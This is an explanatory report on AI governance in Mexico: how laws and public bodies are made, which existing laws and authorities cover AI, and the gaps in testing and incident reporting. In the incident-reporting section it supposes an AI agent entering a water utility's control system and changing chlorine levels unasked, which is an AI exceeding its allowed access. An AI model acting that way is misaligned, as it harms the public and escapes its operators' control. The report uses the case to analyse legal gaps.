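# AI governance in Mexico and the proposals for a national AI safety agency

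## How does Mexico make laws and create public bodies, and what is an AI safety agency?

Mexico has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI), and as of 5 December 2026 no vote on one had been reported in either chamber of Congress. Authorities instead apply the laws they oversee, which Congress wrote for other purposes such as data protection, copyright and criminal law, to AI as cases come up. A Senate committee on AI, chaired by Senator Rolando Zapata Bello, released a draft general law in April 2026, but Hoy Tamaulipas' *Senado busca regular inteligencia artificial ante riesgos para empleos y privacidad* (2026) described it in late October as still in development. Two deputies, Patricia Mercado and Mariana Benítez, are preparing a separate bill, according to Quadratín Querétaro's *Presenta AMDC ante Senado 58 propuestas para ley de IA* (2026). A proposal to amend the Constitution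 so that Congress can legislate on AI is also pending. On 3 December, President Claudia Sheinbaum called regulation "indispensable" and announced that forums of specialists and legislators would begin discussing it in 2027, according to Gutierrez's *Sheinbaum considera indispensable regular la inteligencia artificial en México* (2026).

### From initiative to publication

Mexico is a federation of 31 states and Mexico City. Its federal Congress has a Chamber of Deputies with 500 members and a Senate with 128. A law begins as an initiative (*iniciativa*), a bill formally presented to Congress by someone with the right to do so. Article 71 of the Constitution gives that right to the president, individual deputies and senators, the state legislatures, and groups of citizens equal to 0.13 per cent of registered voters. A text that a committee circulates for comment is not yet an initiative, even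 if it is fully drafted.

Most bills can start in either chamber, but those on taxes, public loans and troop recruitment must start in the Chamber of Deputies. The chamber's leadership sends the bill to one or more committees, and most bills get no further. To move a bill on, the committee must approve a *dictamen*, a report that sets out its reasoning and the exact text for the vote. For example, the Cámara de Diputados' *Diario de los Debates* (2026), the chamber's official record, shows that on 29 April 2026 the leadership gave formal notice of a Justice Committee dictamen on crimes committed with AI and digital editing programs. The newspaper El Cronista reported that the deputies backed the text, which would punish anyone who spreads intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether real or AI-made.

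A dictamen can still wait a long time for a place on the agenda, which the party leaders control through the Junta de Coordinación Política. *Una semana clave para la innovación y las libertades* (Gómez, 2026) describes a week in October when the Junta put four dictámenes at the top of the agenda, on subjects from land registries to digital payments. Once a dictamen reaches the floor, members vote on it "in general", meaning the bill as a whole, and "in particular", meaning the articles that someone wants to change. For short bills, they often hold both votes at once. A simple majority of the members present is enough.

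The bill then goes to the other chamber, which repeats the process. If the second chamber approves it unchanged, it goes to the president. If the second chamber amends it, only the amended parts return to the first. If the second chamber rejects it, the first can pass it again and send it back once, but a second rejection blocks the bill for that session. The president has 30 days to return a bill with objections, which Congress can override with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. The last step is publication in the *Diario Oficial de la Federación*, the official gazette. Mexican headlines saying that deputies approved an AI bill are therefore easy to misread, because the bill may be months from becoming law or may never become one.

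### Amending the Constitution

Article 73 of the Constitution lists the subjects on which the federal Congress may legislate, and adding a subject requires a constitutional amendment rather than an ordinary law. Under Article 135, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present in each chamber, which is 334 deputies and 86 senators at full attendance. A majority of the legislatures of the states and Mexico City, at least 17 of 32, must then approve it.

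These thresholds are high, but Congress has met them often in recent years. In March 2026, the deputies declared an amendment on the 40-hour working week valid after 22 local legislatures had approved it, according to El Cronista. A 2025 amendment on extortion is closer to what legislators have in mind for AI. Each state defined extortion in its own way, and Congress wanted one law for the whole country. It first amended Article 73 to give itself the power to pass one, with the approval of 25 state legislatures, El Cronista reported. The president's bill for the law then arrived on 21 October 2025 and went to the Justice Committee, according to the Cámara de Diputados' *Diario de los Debates* (2025).

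Gabriela Jiménez, a deputy leader of the governing party Morena in the Chamber of Deputies, proposed the equivalent first step for AI in August 2026. Her initiative would let Congress pass laws on the use and implementation of AI systems, according to Vanguardia's *Presentan iniciativa para facultar al Congreso a legislar en materia de IA* (2026). La Verdad's *Legislaría Congreso uso de la IA* (2026) reported that it would amend section XVII of Article 73. That section already covers telecommunications and information technology. Whether Congress needs the amendment is disputed, but La República's *Cámara de Diputados de México reconoció regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) reported in September that at least one group of deputies would support Sheinbaum's call to act on AI once the constitutional reform had passed. No report of a vote on Jiménez's initiative had appeared by early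 December.

A general AI law must therefore still go through most of the legislative process. In mid-November, López-Portillo (2026) wrote in *¿Qué ley de IA necesita México?* that Congress wanted to regulate AI before the end of the year, and warned that a hurried law could do as much damage as having no rules. The Senate committee was still gathering contributions for its text in late October, so both chambers look very unlikely to pass the law before the ordinary session ends on 15 December.

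Sheinbaum wants a discussion before Mexico regulates AI so that the country does not "commit an error", but she also does not want to leave it vulnerable, Castillo Vázquez (2026) reported in *México no puede quedarse atrás en la regulación de la IA*. The subjects she listed include education, business, public services and data centres. She said she had already asked a recent visitor from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, for the company's view on regulation. Zócalo's *Aplaza Sheinbaum a 2027 foros para regular la inteligencia artificial en México* (2026) treated her announcement of forums in 2027 as a postponement, because she had raised the need for regulation earlier in the year. Her party, Morena, and its allies won more than two-thirds of the seats in the Chamber of Deputies and close to two-thirds of those in the Senate in the 2024 election, so a major bill is unlikely to advance if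 she wants to delay it.

### Federal laws and general laws

The Senate text is a draft *general* law, and "general" has a technical meaning in Mexico. A federal law deals with a subject that belongs to the federation, such as copyright, and federal authorities normally enforce it. The copyright reform that deputies were due to debate in October would make internet providers liable for some infringements by their users and, as Gómez explained, would let a single federal body, the industrial property institute IMPI, fine them.

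A general law (*ley general*) divides the duties on a shared subject among the federation, the states and the municipalities, and it binds all three. The states can then pass their own laws on the subject if they respect that division and any minimum standards. Under the General Health Law, for example, the federal government controls medicines, while the states run many local health services. The animal welfare bill that the Senate sent to the deputies in the autumn of 2026 would also be a general law, and Gómez described its purpose as a national floor of protection.

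The choice between a federal law and a general law determines who would carry out AI regulation. Under a federal law, one national authority could supervise a hospital's diagnostic software in Mérida and a bank's credit model in Monterrey, within the limits of federal powers. A general law could also give duties to state and municipal governments, which use AI themselves in policing, schools and benefits. This would cover more uses of AI, but it would also require 32 local governments to find staff who understand AI.

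### The legal forms of a public body

Mexican law offers several kinds of public body to carry out whichever type of law Congress chooses. Apart from the bodies the Constitution creates, the main statute is the Congreso de la Unión's *Ley Orgánica de la Administración Pública Federal* (1976), which organises the federal executive. The kinds of body differ mainly in how far the president and ministers can control them through their funding and leadership.

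| Legal form | What creates it | Budget | Appointment and dismissal of its head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous constitutional body | A constitutional amendment | The body drafts its own budget and the finance ministry includes it in the federal bill; the deputies decide the amount | The Constitution sets the procedure, usually with a vote in Congress and a fixed term; dismissal needs a serious cause |
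| Decentralised body | An act of Congress or a presidential decree | It has its own assets and sometimes its own income; federal money reaches it through the ministry that coordinates its sector | The president normally appoints and dismisses, unless its founding law provides otherwise |
| Deconcentrated body | A law, a decree or a ministry's internal regulations | Part of the ministry's budget | The president or the minister normally appoints and dismisses, unless a law provides otherwise |
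| Unit of a ministry | The ministry's internal regulations | The ministry allocates it | The minister normally appoints and dismisses, within civil service rules |

The central bank, the Banco de México, is an autonomous constitutional body. The president nominates its governor, the Senate must approve the nominee, and the president cannot dismiss the governor over a disagreement about interest rates. Profeco, the consumer protection agency, is a decentralised body. It belongs to the executive branch but has its own legal personality, so it can own property and sign contracts in its own name. Cofepris, which authorises medicines, is a deconcentrated body of the health ministry. It makes its own technical decisions but has no legal personality separate from the ministry's.

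A public body can have strong powers even if it has little independence from the government. Cofepris can refuse a licence or close a factory, although the president appoints its head on the health minister's proposal. A body's powers come from the laws it enforces, while its legal form determines how easily a government can pressure it when it uses them. Congress can also make bodies with weaker legal forms more independent. Under Article 89 of the Constitution, the president can freely dismiss officials only where no other rule exists, so a statute can give the head of a decentralised body a fixed term or require the Senate to confirm the appointment.

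The way a public body is created also affects how easily it can be abolished. A president can dissolve a body created by decree with another decree, but closing one that Congress created by law requires another law. Constitutional status gives the strongest protection, but in December 2024 Congress and the state legislatures amended the Constitution to abolish several autonomous bodies, including the regulators for telecommunications and competition and the institute for transparency and data protection. Most telecommunications regulation then passed to a deconcentrated commission inside the Agency for Digital Transformation and Telecommunications (ATDT), the federal executive's body for digital policy. Anyone who proposes an autonomous AI authority is therefore seeking the form that is hardest to obtain, from a majority that recently abolished bodies of that kind.

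### What an AI safety agency does

An AI safety agency is a public body whose main task is to assess and reduce serious harm from AI systems. For example, a model could help an amateur build a weapon, or automated decisions could wrongly cut thousands of people off from a benefit. The agency may or may not have the power to issue binding orders. An AI safety institute is a government technical body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, usually without that power. An AI regulator has that power and sets binding rules, inspects companies and imposes penalties.

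People who call for "an AI agency" may have any of these jobs in mind:

- Testing models. Staff run structured trials, called model evaluations, to find out what a model can do and how it behaves, including any dangerous abilities. They need engineers, computing power and access to the model, preferably before its release.
- Setting standards. The agency writes down how developers should test a system or what they should document. Companies may follow a standard voluntarily, or because a law makes it compulsory.
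- Licensing. Nobody may sell or use certain systems without the agency's permission, as with medicines. This is the strongest way to prevent harm, and it is slow, since the agency has to decide every application.
- Investigating incidents. After a failure, the agency works out what went wrong. Under international aviation rules, accident investigators look for causes in order to prevent the next crash and leave blame to others, partly so that pilots and airlines will talk to them.
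- Punishing breaches, through fines, suspensions or bans.
- Promoting the industry, with grants, training or help for investors.

Some of these jobs conflict when one agency does them all. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear reactors and regulated their safety until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that it put promotion ahead of safety. Mexican proposals also tend to combine functions. López-Portillo's article recommends an independent body to coordinate, supervise and regulate AI, and each of those words could cover several jobs on the list.

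Testing and punishing are the two functions people most often confuse. Suppose a developer is two weeks from releasing a new model. Government testers get early access under a confidentiality agreement and find that a request worded in a certain way makes the model give working instructions for sabotaging a city's water pumps. They tell the developer, which fixes the fault and releases the model a month late. Nobody has broken a law, so there is nothing to fine. The testers needed skill and the company's cooperation, and they used no legal powers.

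Suppose the model is already on sale and the law obliges developers to block such instructions. An authority that wants to fine the company has to prove the breach, notify the company, hear its defence and give written reasons that will survive a challenge in the federal administrative court. It needs lawyers and inspectors as much as engineers. If the authority shares an office with the testers, the developer has a reason to be less open next time, since whatever it shows them could become evidence against it. Congress could address this by making access compulsory, or by limiting what the testers may pass on to the people who impose the fines. If a testing body relies on goodwill, a company can refuse to let it in.

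## Which existing Mexican laws apply to AI?

Which Mexican laws apply to an AI system depends on what it does. A model that scores borrowers falls under data protection and financial law, one that reads X-rays falls under health law, and a tool that copies an actor's voice falls under labour and copyright law. Congress has recently added a few rules that mention AI by name. In July, El Economista's *México regula la inteligencia artificial por sectores mientras aplaza la ley general* (2026) described them as scattered rules on particular activities, such as cloning performers and managing platform work by algorithm.

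### Personal data

Congress replaced both of its main data protection laws on 20 March 2025. The Cámara de Diputados (2025) has published the text of both new laws. The *Ley Federal de Protección de Datos Personales en Posesión de los Particulares* applies to companies and private individuals, and the *Ley General de Protección de Datos Personales en Posesión de Sujetos Obligados* applies to public bodies, from federal ministries down to municipalities. Neither law defines AI, but both count automated procedures as processing, so they cover training a model on information about identifiable people or using a model to rank them.

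A company normally needs a person's consent to process their data, but this consent can often be tacit. Under article 7 of the private-sector law, someone consents tacitly if they have had access to the privacy notice and do not object. Financial data need express consent, and sensitive data, such as health records or political opinions, need express written consent. Under article 11, a company that collected data for one purpose must ask for consent again before using them for another. This seems to apply to a shop that decides to train a model on its customers' delivery records.

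The law is less clear on training with material from the open web. The private-sector law waives consent for data in publicly accessible sources, but it defines these as databases that a legal provision opens to public consultation. An ordinary social media page does not obviously qualify. The public-sector law has a broader definition, and its article 5 expressly includes websites open to general consultation. A strict reading of the private-sector definition would cause serious problems for private developers, who take much of their training text from the web.

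Article 26 of the private-sector law and article 41 of the public-sector law let people object to automated decisions. This right applies when the processing evaluates, "without human intervention", personal attributes such as economic situation, health, work performance or reliability, and either has unwanted legal effects or significantly affects the person's interests, rights or freedoms. The private-sector law that Congress repealed in 2025 had no such clause, so this is a gain for the public.

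The condition about human intervention is weak because neither law sets a minimum for how much the person must do. If an employee glances at each score and clicks to confirm it, the company can argue that a human intervened. The right also only lets people object or demand that the processing stop. Neither article adds a right to an explanation or to a new decision by a person.

The Ministry of Anti-Corruption and Good Governance enforces the private-sector law and can fine a company up to 320,000 times the UMA, a unit the government updates every year. At the 2026 value of about 117 pesos, that is roughly 37.5 million pesos. The ministry can impose more for repeated breaches or sensitive data.

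Public bodies have one duty that companies do not. Before they launch a system that involves "intensive or relevant" processing of personal data, they must assess its impact on data protection and send the assessment to the supervising authority 30 working days ahead. This is the closest thing in Mexican data law to a check before release, but it has several holes:

- The public body itself judges whether the processing is intensive or relevant.
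- Article 69 appears to require three conditions together: inherent risks, sensitive data and transfers to others. A system that ranked families for a benefit by income alone might therefore escape.
- The authority can only make non-binding recommendations.
- Under article 73, the body can skip the assessment in an emergency, or if it believes that the assessment could compromise what the system is meant to achieve.

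The assessment also concerns privacy, so a city could pass it with a model that protects everyone's data but sends ambulances to the wrong addresses.

### Consumers, patients and bank customers

Article 32 of the Federal Consumer Protection Law requires advertising to be truthful and verifiable, so a company that advertises a tutoring app as error-free must be able to prove it. Article 25 Bis lets Profeco, the consumer agency, suspend sales of a product or service that may harm the life, health, safety or finances of a group of consumers. In principle, Profeco could use this power against a dangerous chatbot, but it would first have to identify the danger, and the developer has no duty to hand over test results in advance. The law also excludes services that the financial authorities supervise, so a complaint about a bank's model must be filed elsewhere.

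Health law is the strictest of the older regimes. Under article 376 of the General Health Law, medical devices need a sanitary registration before they can be sold, and NOM-241 of 2021, the official standard on making medical devices, covers software with a medical purpose. The manufacturer of a program that looks for tumours in scans must therefore give Cofepris, the health regulator, evidence that the program is safe and works. Another standard, NOM-240, requires reports of adverse incidents once a device is in use. Both duties depend on the manufacturer's declared purpose, so they do not cover a general chatbot that answers questions about chest pain if its developer does not sell it as a medical device, even though it can affect as many patients as a registered one.

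Financial regulators also examine models, mainly to protect the banks. A bank that wants to use its own model to calculate how much capital it needs against bad loans must get authorisation from the banking commission, the CNBV, which checks whether the model predicts losses well. A model can pass and still lead a bank to reject some applicants unfairly, because those rejections cost the bank very little.

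### Workers and performers

The Federal Labour Law has had a chapter on digital platforms since June 2025. Companies that run delivery and ride apps must give their workers a policy on algorithmic management, which explains how automated systems affect matters such as work assignments. This is one of the few Mexican rules that require anyone to describe an algorithm to the people it affects. It applies to the platform as an employer, and developers that sell it software have no matching duty.

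A second reform, on performers, appeared in the official gazette on 14 May 2026. It amended the labour and copyright laws to regulate the use of AI on artists' voices, images and performances. The law firm Galicia called it the first sectoral regulation of AI in Mexico, which is fair only if one excludes the platform rules. In the April text from the Cámara de Diputados (2026), the main labour clause, article 305 Bis, requires performers' employment contracts to specify the conditions and pay for using their image or voice through AI "or any other technology". The chapter covers actors, musicians and dubbing artists, among others. El Cronista reported before the reform took effect that companies using a voice without consent could face claims in the labour courts.

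People who are not performers have older protections. Article 87 of the Federal Copyright Law allows the use or publication of a person's portrait only with their express consent. On 23 February 2026, the Supreme Court upheld that article and the fines for violating it for profit, according to El Cronista (2026). The case, Amparo Directo en Revisión 2808/2025, was about an unauthorised photograph in promotional material and did not involve AI. A court would still have to decide whether a synthetic likeness counts as a portrait. If it does, anyone whose face appears in an AI-made advertisement without their consent would have a claim.

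### The Supreme Court on works made by AI

The Supreme Court has dealt directly with AI in one copyright case, Amparo Directo 6/2025. A direct *amparo* is a constitutional challenge to a court's final judgment. Gerald García Báez used Leonardo, an AI image generator, to make an avatar from photographs of himself and some instructions, then asked the copyright office, INDAUTOR, to register it. When INDAUTOR asked how much of the creative work was his, he answered that Leonardo had generated the avatar by itself. He wanted the AI to have the moral rights, which protect an author's personal link to a work, and wanted the economic rights for himself.

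INDAUTOR rejected the application, and the intellectual property chamber of the federal administrative court upheld the rejection on 30 August 2024. García then filed his *amparo*, and the Supreme Court agreed in January 2025 to take the case over from a lower court. Its Second Chamber ruled against him on 2 July 2025, according to CoinGeek. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico says works created by AI cannot be granted copyright* (2025) reports that the decision was unanimous. The chamber published it on 28 August, according to the law firm Pérez-Llorca's *Comentario a la sentencia dictada en el Amparo Directo 6/2025* (2025).

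Justice Lenia Batres Guadarrama's draft judgment in the SCJN's *Amparo Directo 6/2025* (2025) proposed the same outcome and set out the reasoning. Article 12 of the copyright law defines an author as a natural person who created a work, and article 3 protects only original creations. Leonardo is not a natural person, so it cannot be an author or hold moral rights. García had argued that this discriminated against the creativity of machines. In response, the draft cited a precedent in which the Court's First Chamber found it objective and reasonable to recognise only natural persons as authors.

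The draft then goes beyond the statute, arguing that an AI system cannot make an original work because it lacks human experience, perception and feelings, and that it could not express feelings even if it one day acquired "a sort of consciousness". These broad claims about the nature of machines were unnecessary, because the definition of an author was enough to decide the case. They could become awkward if Congress changes that definition.

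As a result, nobody owns a purely AI-made image. Mexico Business News' *SCJN Declares AI-Generated Works Are Public Domain in Mexico* quotes a passage of the judgment that places AI products in the public domain. García's case was easy because he had told INDAUTOR that the machine did the creative work. An illustrator who spends a week reworking an AI sketch has a much better claim to authorship, but the ruling sets no threshold for how much human work is enough. It also covers only what AI systems produce, so it doesn't settle whether developers may train them on protected works without permission.

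### The film and audiovisual law

The Senate approved a new film law in April 2026 with 87 votes in favour. It appeared in the official gazette on 22 May, replaced a 1992 law and extended the rules to streaming platforms for the first time, according to Galicia (2026). El Sol de Tlaxcala's *Nueva Ley Federal de Cine* (2026) confirms that it is in force.

The film law has less to do with AI than some of the publicity suggests. FESAAL, a Latin American federation of audiovisual authors' societies, wrote in *Mexico Has a New Film Law* (2026) that the law "begins to shield creators" from the impact of AI. The first 22 articles of the *Ley Federal de Cine y el Audiovisual* (Diario Oficial de la Federación, 2026), which contain the definitions and production rules, do not mention AI. Specific protection for actors' voices and images comes from the labour and copyright reform that Congress published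 eight days earlier.

Article 7 of the film law requires producers who act as employers to comply with labour and copyright law, so a studio that clones an actor's voice without the required contract clause also breaks the film law. Article 6 leaves the definition of a film's authors to the copyright law, which recognises only natural persons as authors.

A film normally counts as a national production only if Mexican holders have at least 20 per cent of its economic rights, or 10 per cent in some cases. If purely AI-made works belong to the public domain, a film generated entirely by AI has no economic rights. It would therefore seem unable to qualify, although nothing in those articles excludes it by name.

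### Fake sexual images and civil damages

Since 2021, Article 199 Octies of the Federal Criminal Code has made it a crime to share intimate sexual images, video or audio of an adult without consent, punishable by three to six years in prison and a fine. The reform is part of a group of laws known as the Ley Olimpia, after the activist Olimpia Coral Melo. Article 199 Nonies applies the same penalties when the material does not correspond to the person it identifies, which fits a deepfake that puts a woman's face on someone else's body.

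Prosecutors still have reason to want clearer wording. Article 14 of the Constitution forbids criminal punishment by analogy, so an offence must match the text of the law exactly. Article 199 Nonies covers people who spread false material, but it is less clear whether someone who makes a deepfake without sharing it commits a crime. The text deputies backed in April 2026 would expressly name AI-made images. Several states also have their own offences.

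Prosecutors and judges can also order platforms to block or delete the images under the general law on violence against women, which defines digital violence to include "real or simulated" sexual images. Victims can claim money for moral damage, meaning harm to feelings, reputation or private life, under article 1916 of the Federal Civil Code or its state equivalents. All these remedies apply to the person who made or shared the image and the site that hosts it, but none requires the company behind the image generator to stop its tool from producing such images.

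### Example: a lender's model rejects an applicant

Suppose Lucía, who runs a bakery in Puebla, applies for a 60,000-peso loan through a lender's app. A model rejects her application within seconds, and no employee looks at it. Her main rights are against the lender, under the private-sector data law. All time limits in that law are in working days.

1. **She asks for her data.** Under article 22 she can request the personal data that the lender holds about her and general information on how it uses them. The request is free, and the lender has 20 days to answer. The reply should include the income figures that the model used. It should arguably include her score too, since the law defines personal data as any information concerning an identifiable person.
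2. **She corrects any mistakes.** If the lender recorded her income wrongly, article 23 entitles her to a correction. If the mistake is in her credit bureau file, she needs a different law, because article 1 exempts credit bureaus from this one in the matters that their own statute covers. Under that statute she can get a free report once a year and dispute an entry. The bureau then asks the company that reported the debt, and must change the entry as she requests if the company does not reply within 30 calendar days.
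3. **She objects to the automated decision.** She invokes article 26 and gives the lender a legitimate reason, for instance that a model assessed her finances without human intervention and shut her out of credit. The lender again has 20 days to reply. If it accepts, it has 15 more to act.
4. **She complains to the ministry.** If the lender refuses, she has 15 days to take the case to the Ministry of Anti-Corruption and Good Governance. If it ignores her, she can go there once its deadline has passed. The ministry hears both sides, may try to settle the dispute, and should decide within 50 days. It can confirm, revoke or modify the lender's answer, and a lender that loses normally has ten days to comply.
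5. **She goes to court.** Either side can challenge the ministry's decision through an *amparo* before specialised judges. If Lucía wants compensation, she has to claim it separately under article 53 and the civil law, because any fine goes to the state.

The objection and the complaint together can take 85 working days, or about four months, and this can stretch to seven months if the lender and the ministry both extend their deadlines. By then, the bakery may well have closed or found the money elsewhere.

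Even if Lucía wins outright, she might not get a loan. Article 26 entitles her to stop the automated processing, but it does not oblige the lender to have a person consider her application afterwards, so the lender could comply by closing her file. The lender can also argue that the right to object does not apply to processing needed to meet a legal duty, because banking law obliges banks to assess whether borrowers can repay. That defence should fail if a human could do the assessment, but Lucía would have to make that argument.

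Lucía has no clear right to know why the model rejected her. A 2011 regulation under the old data law came closer to giving her one. It required companies to tell people when they made a decision without human judgement, and let people ask for reconsideration through whatever mechanism the company had. The 2025 decree did not list that regulation among the texts it repealed, but it ordered the president to adapt existing regulations to the new law. Lucía could cite the 2011 regulation if no newer one has replaced it, but the lender could dispute that it still applies.

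Discrimination would be even harder to prove. If Lucía suspects that the model lowers the scores of women or people from her neighbourhood, she can complain to Conapred, the federal anti-discrimination council. She would need other applicants' results to show a pattern, but her right of access does not cover them. No general rule requires the lender to compare results across groups before it uses the model.

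### Testing, incident reports and disclosure

The law gives Lucía rights after a decision but puts few duties on the lender before it. The main question for safety is whether anyone must test a system before release, report its failures or disclose how it works, and the answer depends on the sector.

| System | Check before use | Reports of failures | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's system that uses personal data | None required of the company; the ministry may study the privacy impact of new kinds of processing | The company must tell people about security breaches that significantly affect them | A privacy notice listing the data and purposes |
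| A public body's system that uses personal data | A privacy assessment for some systems, with non-binding advice | The body must tell the people affected and the authority about such breaches | A privacy notice that also gives the legal basis |
| Software that counts as a medical device | Registration with Cofepris | Manufacturers must report adverse incidents | Labels and instructions for use |
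| A platform's system for managing workers | No specific duty | No specific duty | A policy on algorithmic management |
| A general-purpose model | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty |

The last row matters most for the kind of harm that AI safety institutes study. Developers can release a general-purpose model in Mexico without testing whether it helps people make weapons or break into computer systems, and they need not show anyone the results of any such tests they do run. They also have no specific duty to publish what they trained the model on, what it can do or which safeguards it has.

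Incident reporting has a similar gap, because existing duties depend on the type of harm. Suppose an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) gets into a water utility's control system. If it copies customer records, the data laws require the utility to tell the customers, at least where the breach significantly affects them. If it changes the chlorine levels without accessing personal data, those laws don't require a report. Banks must report security incidents to the CNBV, but no rule requires the agent's developer to tell any Mexican authority what happened. Other users of the same model could then encounter the same fault without warning.

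Criminal and civil law would still apply after an AI agent caused harm. Breaking into a protected computer system is a federal crime, but prosecutors must show that a person acted with intent, and an agent may have done something that nobody asked for. Under article 1913 of the Federal Civil Code, people who use inherently dangerous mechanisms must pay for the damage they cause even if they did nothing unlawful. The article lists hazards such as speed, explosives and electric current, then adds "other analogous causes", a phrase that a judge could extend to an AI agent. The claim would fall first on whoever was using the agent, and the victim would have to prove what caused the damage with technical records that the developer may hold abroad.

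Some companies in Mexico must also follow stricter foreign rules. El Economista's survey of the rules that already bind Mexican businesses includes those on services they offer in Europe, where the European Union has a general AI law. A firm in Guadalajara may therefore have to document a system for its customers in Madrid but not for those in Mexico.

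## Which Mexican authorities oversee AI today?

No Mexican authority has AI as its main task. The law firm CMS, in *AI laws and regulation in Mexico*, calls oversight fragmented and lists a ministry that handles data protection, the consumer agency Profeco and the banking commission CNBV among those that share it. The list leaves out ATDT and the science ministry, SECIHTI, which lead the federal government's own work on AI. Congress set up both in a single decree of November 2024, with mandates that don't mention AI, and they started work on 1 January 2025.

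### ATDT

ATDT has the rank of a ministry, although its name suggests something smaller. The Diario Oficial de la Federación's *Decreto por el que se reforman, adicionan y derogan diversas disposiciones* (2024) lists it alongside the 21 secretariats. It inherited the staff and budget of the president's digital strategy office. Its powers are in article 42 Ter of the public administration law, and several of them would reach an AI system that a federal body wants to use:

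- It sets the rules under which federal bodies buy or rent software and other information technology, and gives a technical opinion on what they acquire.
- It defines the federal government's information security protocols.
- It must agree to the appointment of every federal body's head of information technology.
- It can issue whatever norms and guidelines it needs to do these jobs.

If a ministry wanted to buy a face recognition system, ATDT could use these powers to demand test results first. It has no similar power over a private developer that sells nothing to the federal government, or over a state police force.

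ATDT also has a say in other authorities' rules. The July 2025 law against bureaucratic procedures (Diario Oficial de la Federación, 2025) makes it the national authority for simplification and digitalisation. Under the *Reglamento Interior de la Agencia de Transformación Digital y Telecomunicaciones* (Diario Oficial de la Federación, 2025), one of its directorates reviews the impact analysis that federal bodies prepare for new regulations. A health ministry rule on diagnostic AI would probably have to pass this review, in which the directorate assesses whether a rule brings the most benefit for the least bureaucratic burden. The directorate may therefore object to paperwork required for safety.

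The same internal regulation lists ATDT's units, from cybersecurity to satellites, and none has AI in its name. One directorate has "technological governance" in its title, but its duties are mostly legal, such as handling court cases and contracts. The data intelligence directorate has more to do with AI in practice, since it can analyse data from across the federal government, including public security data.

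Most of ATDT's visible AI work is building tools. Its AI Factory has 20 specialists, according to *ATDT crea fábrica de IA para aduanas, patentes y servicios públicos* (Hernández, 2026). During 2026 they developed risk models for customs, tools for checking invoices, software to allocate patent work faster and a chatbot for tourists. They also built Ventanilla 24/7, which helps people find the right government procedure. *México busca consolidar 'soberanía tecnológica' con Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (Aristegui Noticias, 2026) reports a team of 100 experts from various disciplines, so the two counts may cover different people. An older software factory, with 300 graduates of public universities, had produced 279 digital products by July. States and municipalities can take ATDT's systems from a public repository, so a fault in one system could spread well beyond the federal government.

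ATDT writes the rules for government software, advises on purchases and builds some of the systems. If its customs model began to flag honest importers from one region, its developers and the customs officers who use it would be best placed to notice, and no outside body is responsible for checking the model.

### SECIHTI

SECIHTI took over from Conahcyt, the national science council. Under article 38 Bis of the same law, it makes national policy on science and technology, pays for research and scholarships, and coordinates most of the public research centres, though INFOTEC, the centre for information technology, moved to ATDT. The clause closest to AI lets SECIHTI draw up policies and guidelines for the responsible and ethical use of knowledge and information technology. SECIHTI cannot inspect or fine companies.

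SECIHTI has access to scientists, whom any testing body would need. It backed the candidacy of Carlos Artemio Coello Coello, a Mexican AI researcher, for the United Nations' independent scientific panel on AI, and celebrated his appointment in February, according to SECIHTI (2026). SECIHTI's *La IA no sólo acelera la ciencia* (2026) reports that in August the ministry was still working with ATDT on a national AI policy. Specialists in Periódico Zócalo's *México se rezaga en inteligencia artificial por falta de coordinación* complain that the government's AI efforts are scattered and lack transparency. The division of labour gives their complaint some basis, because SECIHTI has researchers but no authority over software, while ATDT has that authority but is also a developer.

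### The abolition of INAI, IFT and COFECE

Until recently, Mexico had three autonomous bodies that were natural candidates to supervise parts of AI: INAI for personal data and transparency, IFT for telecommunications and broadcasting, and COFECE for competition. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador proposed abolishing them in February 2024, along with four others that handled energy, education and social policy. Both chambers approved the constitutional amendment in November 2024, under Sheinbaum, and it appeared in the official gazette on 20 December.

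After the amendment, each of the three bodies kept working until Congress had passed new laws and a successor was ready. This long handover helps explain why some guides and papers still list them as active. Older texts also contain other outdated names.

| Name in older texts | Successor | Legal form of the successor | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| INAI | Ministry of Anti-Corruption and Good Governance, for most federal data protection | Ministry | March 2025 |
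| IFT | Telecommunications Regulatory Commission (CRT) | Deconcentrated body of ATDT | October 2025 |
| COFECE | National Antimonopoly Commission (CNA) | Decentralised body in the economy ministry's sector | October 2025 |
| Conahcyt, earlier Conacyt | SECIHTI | Ministry | January 2025 |
| National Digital Strategy Coordination | ATDT | Body with the rank of a ministry | January 2025 |

López Obrador argued that the autonomous bodies cost too much, duplicated the work of ministries and served private interests. Sheinbaum added that ministries would carry out the same functions for less money. Some of this is plausible, because the economy ministry and COFECE both dealt with markets, and senior officials at the autonomous bodies earned high salaries. But savings on staff are weak evidence of whether a ministry will act against its own government.

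Critics focus on that problem, and their case is strongest on data protection. Ministries, police forces and social programmes hold enormous amounts of personal data, and a minister whom the president can dismiss now supervises the federal ones. In 2021 Congress created a national register of mobile phone users that would have included biometric data. INAI used its independence to challenge the register in the Supreme Court, which struck it down in 2022. A minister is very unlikely to bring such a case against the president's programme. The National Human Rights Commission and a third of the members of either chamber can still challenge a federal law, but neither has a staff of data protection specialists.

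Critics point out that the state is also a telecoms operator, through a subsidiary of the electricity company CFE. The USMCA requires each country's telecoms regulator to be independent of the operators. According to the Senado de la República, the government's first version of the new telecommunications law would have given the regulator's powers to ATDT itself. After objections to the bill, Congress set up a five-member commission inside ATDT instead.

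Defenders of the reform can point out that the Senate must confirm the president's nominees to the CRT and the CNA, and that both commissions have technical independence by law. The CNA lacks the constitutional protection that COFECE had, but it has kept much of COFECE's expertise, including its former head, who became the CNA's first president. It can also impose larger fines, because Congress raised the maximum for collusion from 10 to 15 per cent of a company's income. A ministry, rather than a similar commission, now oversees data protection.

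### What the successors can do about AI

The Ministry of Anti-Corruption can investigate a company's use of personal data with or without a complaint, which matters for AI because people often do not know that a model has used their data. INAI had begun to work on the subject as part of the Ibero-American Data Protection Network, whose members opened a coordinated action on ChatGPT in May 2023. The ministry has the powers to continue that work, but no comparable case of its own was widely known by early December 2026. Its task may soon change, because in November the Senate approved a measure on personal data in the digital sphere and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, according to *Aprueba Senado protección a datos personas en ámbito digital* (Robles de la Rosa, 2026).

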